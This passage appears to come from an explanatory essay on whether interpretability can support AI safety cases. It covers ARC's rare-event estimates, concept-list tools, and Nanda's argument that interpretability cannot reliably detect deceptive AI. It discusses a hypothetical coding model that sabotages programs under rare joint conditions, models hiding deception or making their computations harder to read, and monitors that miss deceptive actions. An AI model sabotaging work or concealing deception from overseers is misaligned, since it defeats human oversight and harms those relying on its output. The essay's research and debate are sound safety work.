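Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has taken this approach with its mechanistic estimates. ARC says that one application is estimating the probability of very rare events, and that partial success could be useful even without a full understanding of a model.

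For example, suppose a coding model sabotages a program only when four conditions hold at once, and each holds in 1% of cases. If the conditions are independent, sabotage happens once in 100 million cases. A test of 10,000 cases would almost certainly show no sabotage but would show each condition about 100 times. Someone who knew from the model's structure that sabotage requires all four could estimate the risk by multiplying the four rates, without seeing any sabotage.

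The estimate could also be badly wrong. If a single phrase in the input tends to trigger all four conditions, the true rate could be as high as 1%. A good method would have to find that connection in the weights. ARC can't yet do this well enough for its 432-parameter network, so it is a long way from estimating such risks in a language model.

If ARC succeeded, a safety case would no longer require people to understand the model, but they would have to trust the estimation method. They could test the method on failures common enough to count, then assume that it stays accurate for much rarer ones. The estimate would also apply only to a specified mix of inputs, and an attacker could choose inputs that rarely occur in that mix.

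Another middle position is to base the safety case on tools, such as the prototype from Steinhardt's group, whose answers pass through a short list of concepts that people can inspect. A commenter on his December 2025 proposal found this very promising, for much the same reasons as safety cases that rely on a model's written reasoning.

But the list does not limit what the model under study can think, so a dangerous plan could affect its behaviour without appearing on the list. To support a universal claim with the list, developers would have to show that the model can't carry out the harmful plan without using concepts that the tool reports. Safety cases based on written reasoning need a similar premise, that the model can't do the harm without writing down some of its thinking.

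### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. At present, developers have to find jailbreaks one at a time. A stronger argument, also common, is that only interpretability can show whether an AI is deceiving people, because a deceptive AI can say whatever they want to hear, but faking its thoughts should be much harder.

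Nanda used to believe that interpretability could reliably detect deception where behavioural tests could not. He argued against this view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), saying that its supporters notice the weaknesses of behavioural tests but overlook similar ones in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is thinking to check their results against. A model also seems to contain a long tail of messy heuristics, and it might learn to make its computations harder to read.

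Nanda's most important objection for a safety case is that it is hard to prove a negative. If researchers look for a circuit for deception and find none, they can't tell whether they missed one. He asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. He is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment where it exists.

One commenter replied that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could deal with the unexplained remainder by running only the part they understood, which would leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Nanda answered that parts people think they understand could still carry unwanted information, for example in the exact strengths of their activations. He added that many heuristics that make sense individually might combine into something nobody expected. He said a stricter definition of understanding might solve this,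 but he doubted that anyone could meet it in practice.

Another commenter said that no explanation had accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the small parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Later work by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests how much ability a model might lose. The small language model they took apart predicted text much less well when it kept only the pieces marked as necessary. A developer could not sell a model that had lost this much ability, even if people understood every remaining piece.

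A more optimistic commenter replied that a complete search for deception is unnecessary. The commenter argued that a capable, nearly aligned model will either pretend to be aligned or help people make its successors more aligned. Researchers would then only need to know whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. That is much easier to determine, but a model that had become better at hiding its deception would also appear less deceptive. The commenter acknowledged that the argument depends on further assumptions.

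Other replies argued that behavioural tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give the same results in every test, so some form of internal evidence may be necessary. The two models must behave differently on some untested input, or the difference between them would not matter. A commenter who works on AI control, which tries to make models safe to use even if they are hostile, pointed out that developers who find deception may also have to convince other people of it. The commenter doubted that evidence from inside a model would do so.

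Nanda concludes that developers should combine several imperfect methods. Two monitors that each miss 10% of deceptive actions will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same actions. Interpretability can therefore be useful even when it is no more accurate than reading the model's output, as long as its mistakes are different. This supports using it as one of several kinds of evidence in a safety case, but the combined evidence would still not prove a universal claim.

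### Whether explanations last longer than answers

Developers replace their models every few months, so a safety case for one model may soon be out of date. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that this is a reason to seek deeper understanding, which is more likely to carry over to later models, or at least to help developers notice before a safety method fails. He expects many pragmatic methods to fail at some point.

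The 151 models that Gross and colleagues trained provide some support. The researchers developed their explanation on one model, and it also held for the others. Their proof programs can calculate a new guarantee from the weights of any model with the same architecture. If a new model used a different method, the short proofs would probably give a poor guarantee even if the model was accurate, which is the kind of warning Gao wants. A list of correct answers about the old model would not provide that warning.

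But those models all had the same architecture and learned the same task. Even a modest change to the architecture can lead a model to learn a different method, as it did for modular addition. An explanation may therefore stop applying too, although researchers can check whether it still holds. Gao also hopes that a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. In that case, knowledge of how to find explanations would carry over, but nobody can test this until an interpretable GPT-1 exists.

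Answers about a model go out of date sooner than a compact explanation of it, but an activation oracle takes so little time to train that developers could build a new one for each release. They would have to measure each new oracle's accuracy, because accuracy has varied so much from one model to the next.

Developers also reuse answers about earlier models. In August, Anthropic argued in part that earlier models had shown no severe, pervasive misalignment, and that the newer ones probably behave similarly because their training was similar. This is reasonable when nothing important has changed between models, but it is hard to know which changes are important without an explanation of why the earlier models behaved well.

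The problem would be worse for models that keep learning while people use them. A commenter on Nanda's essay worried that interpretations of such a model would quickly become outdated. Nanda expected this only if the extra learning used a sizeable fraction of the original training computation, and thought that developers would then have the resources to update their tools regularly. Developers would also have to update the safety case, which Feakins and colleagues say they should do anyway, from the start of development until the system is retired.
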